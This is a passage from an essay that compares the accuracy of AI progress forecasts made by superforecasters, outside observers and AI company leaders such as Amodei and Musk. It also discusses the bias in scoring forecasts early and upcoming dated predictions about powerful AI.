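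The kind of claim also seems to matter more than who makes it, as Wise found for older predictions. Brooks and Musk both build robots, yet their forecasts for driverless cars were years apart. The outsiders who followed AI closely predicted test scores far more accurately than the superforecasters of 2022 did, although they forecast only one year ahead instead of three.

Scoring forecasts early makes outside forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress more than they do. Suppose a group forecasts that 100 events will happen around 2030, and half come early and half late. A judge in 2026 can score only the events that have already happened, all of which came early. This bias affects the olympiad question and the panel's forecasts for 2030. But the superforecasters also underestimated progress on the tournament's three test scores, which avoid this bias because they had a fixed deadline.

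AI companies' boldest forecasts attract the most attention, and nobody has collected all the companies' dated statements and checked the routine ones for accuracy, such as when the next model would be ready. Vague wording also lets a company choose the interpretation that suits it, as Amodei did when he took his forecast that AI would write "90% of code" to mean 90% on many teams.

AI developers and outside forecasters have made conflicting forecasts on the same dated question in only a few cases. Redwood's forecast on code was more accurate than Amodei's, and Yudkowsky's on the olympiad was more accurate than a former developer's. The next such disagreement to be settled is over Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, to which Redwood gives a 6% chance. Musk's date for AGI comes even sooner. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and *Situational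 Awareness a two year scorecard* now lists his date as the end of 2026.
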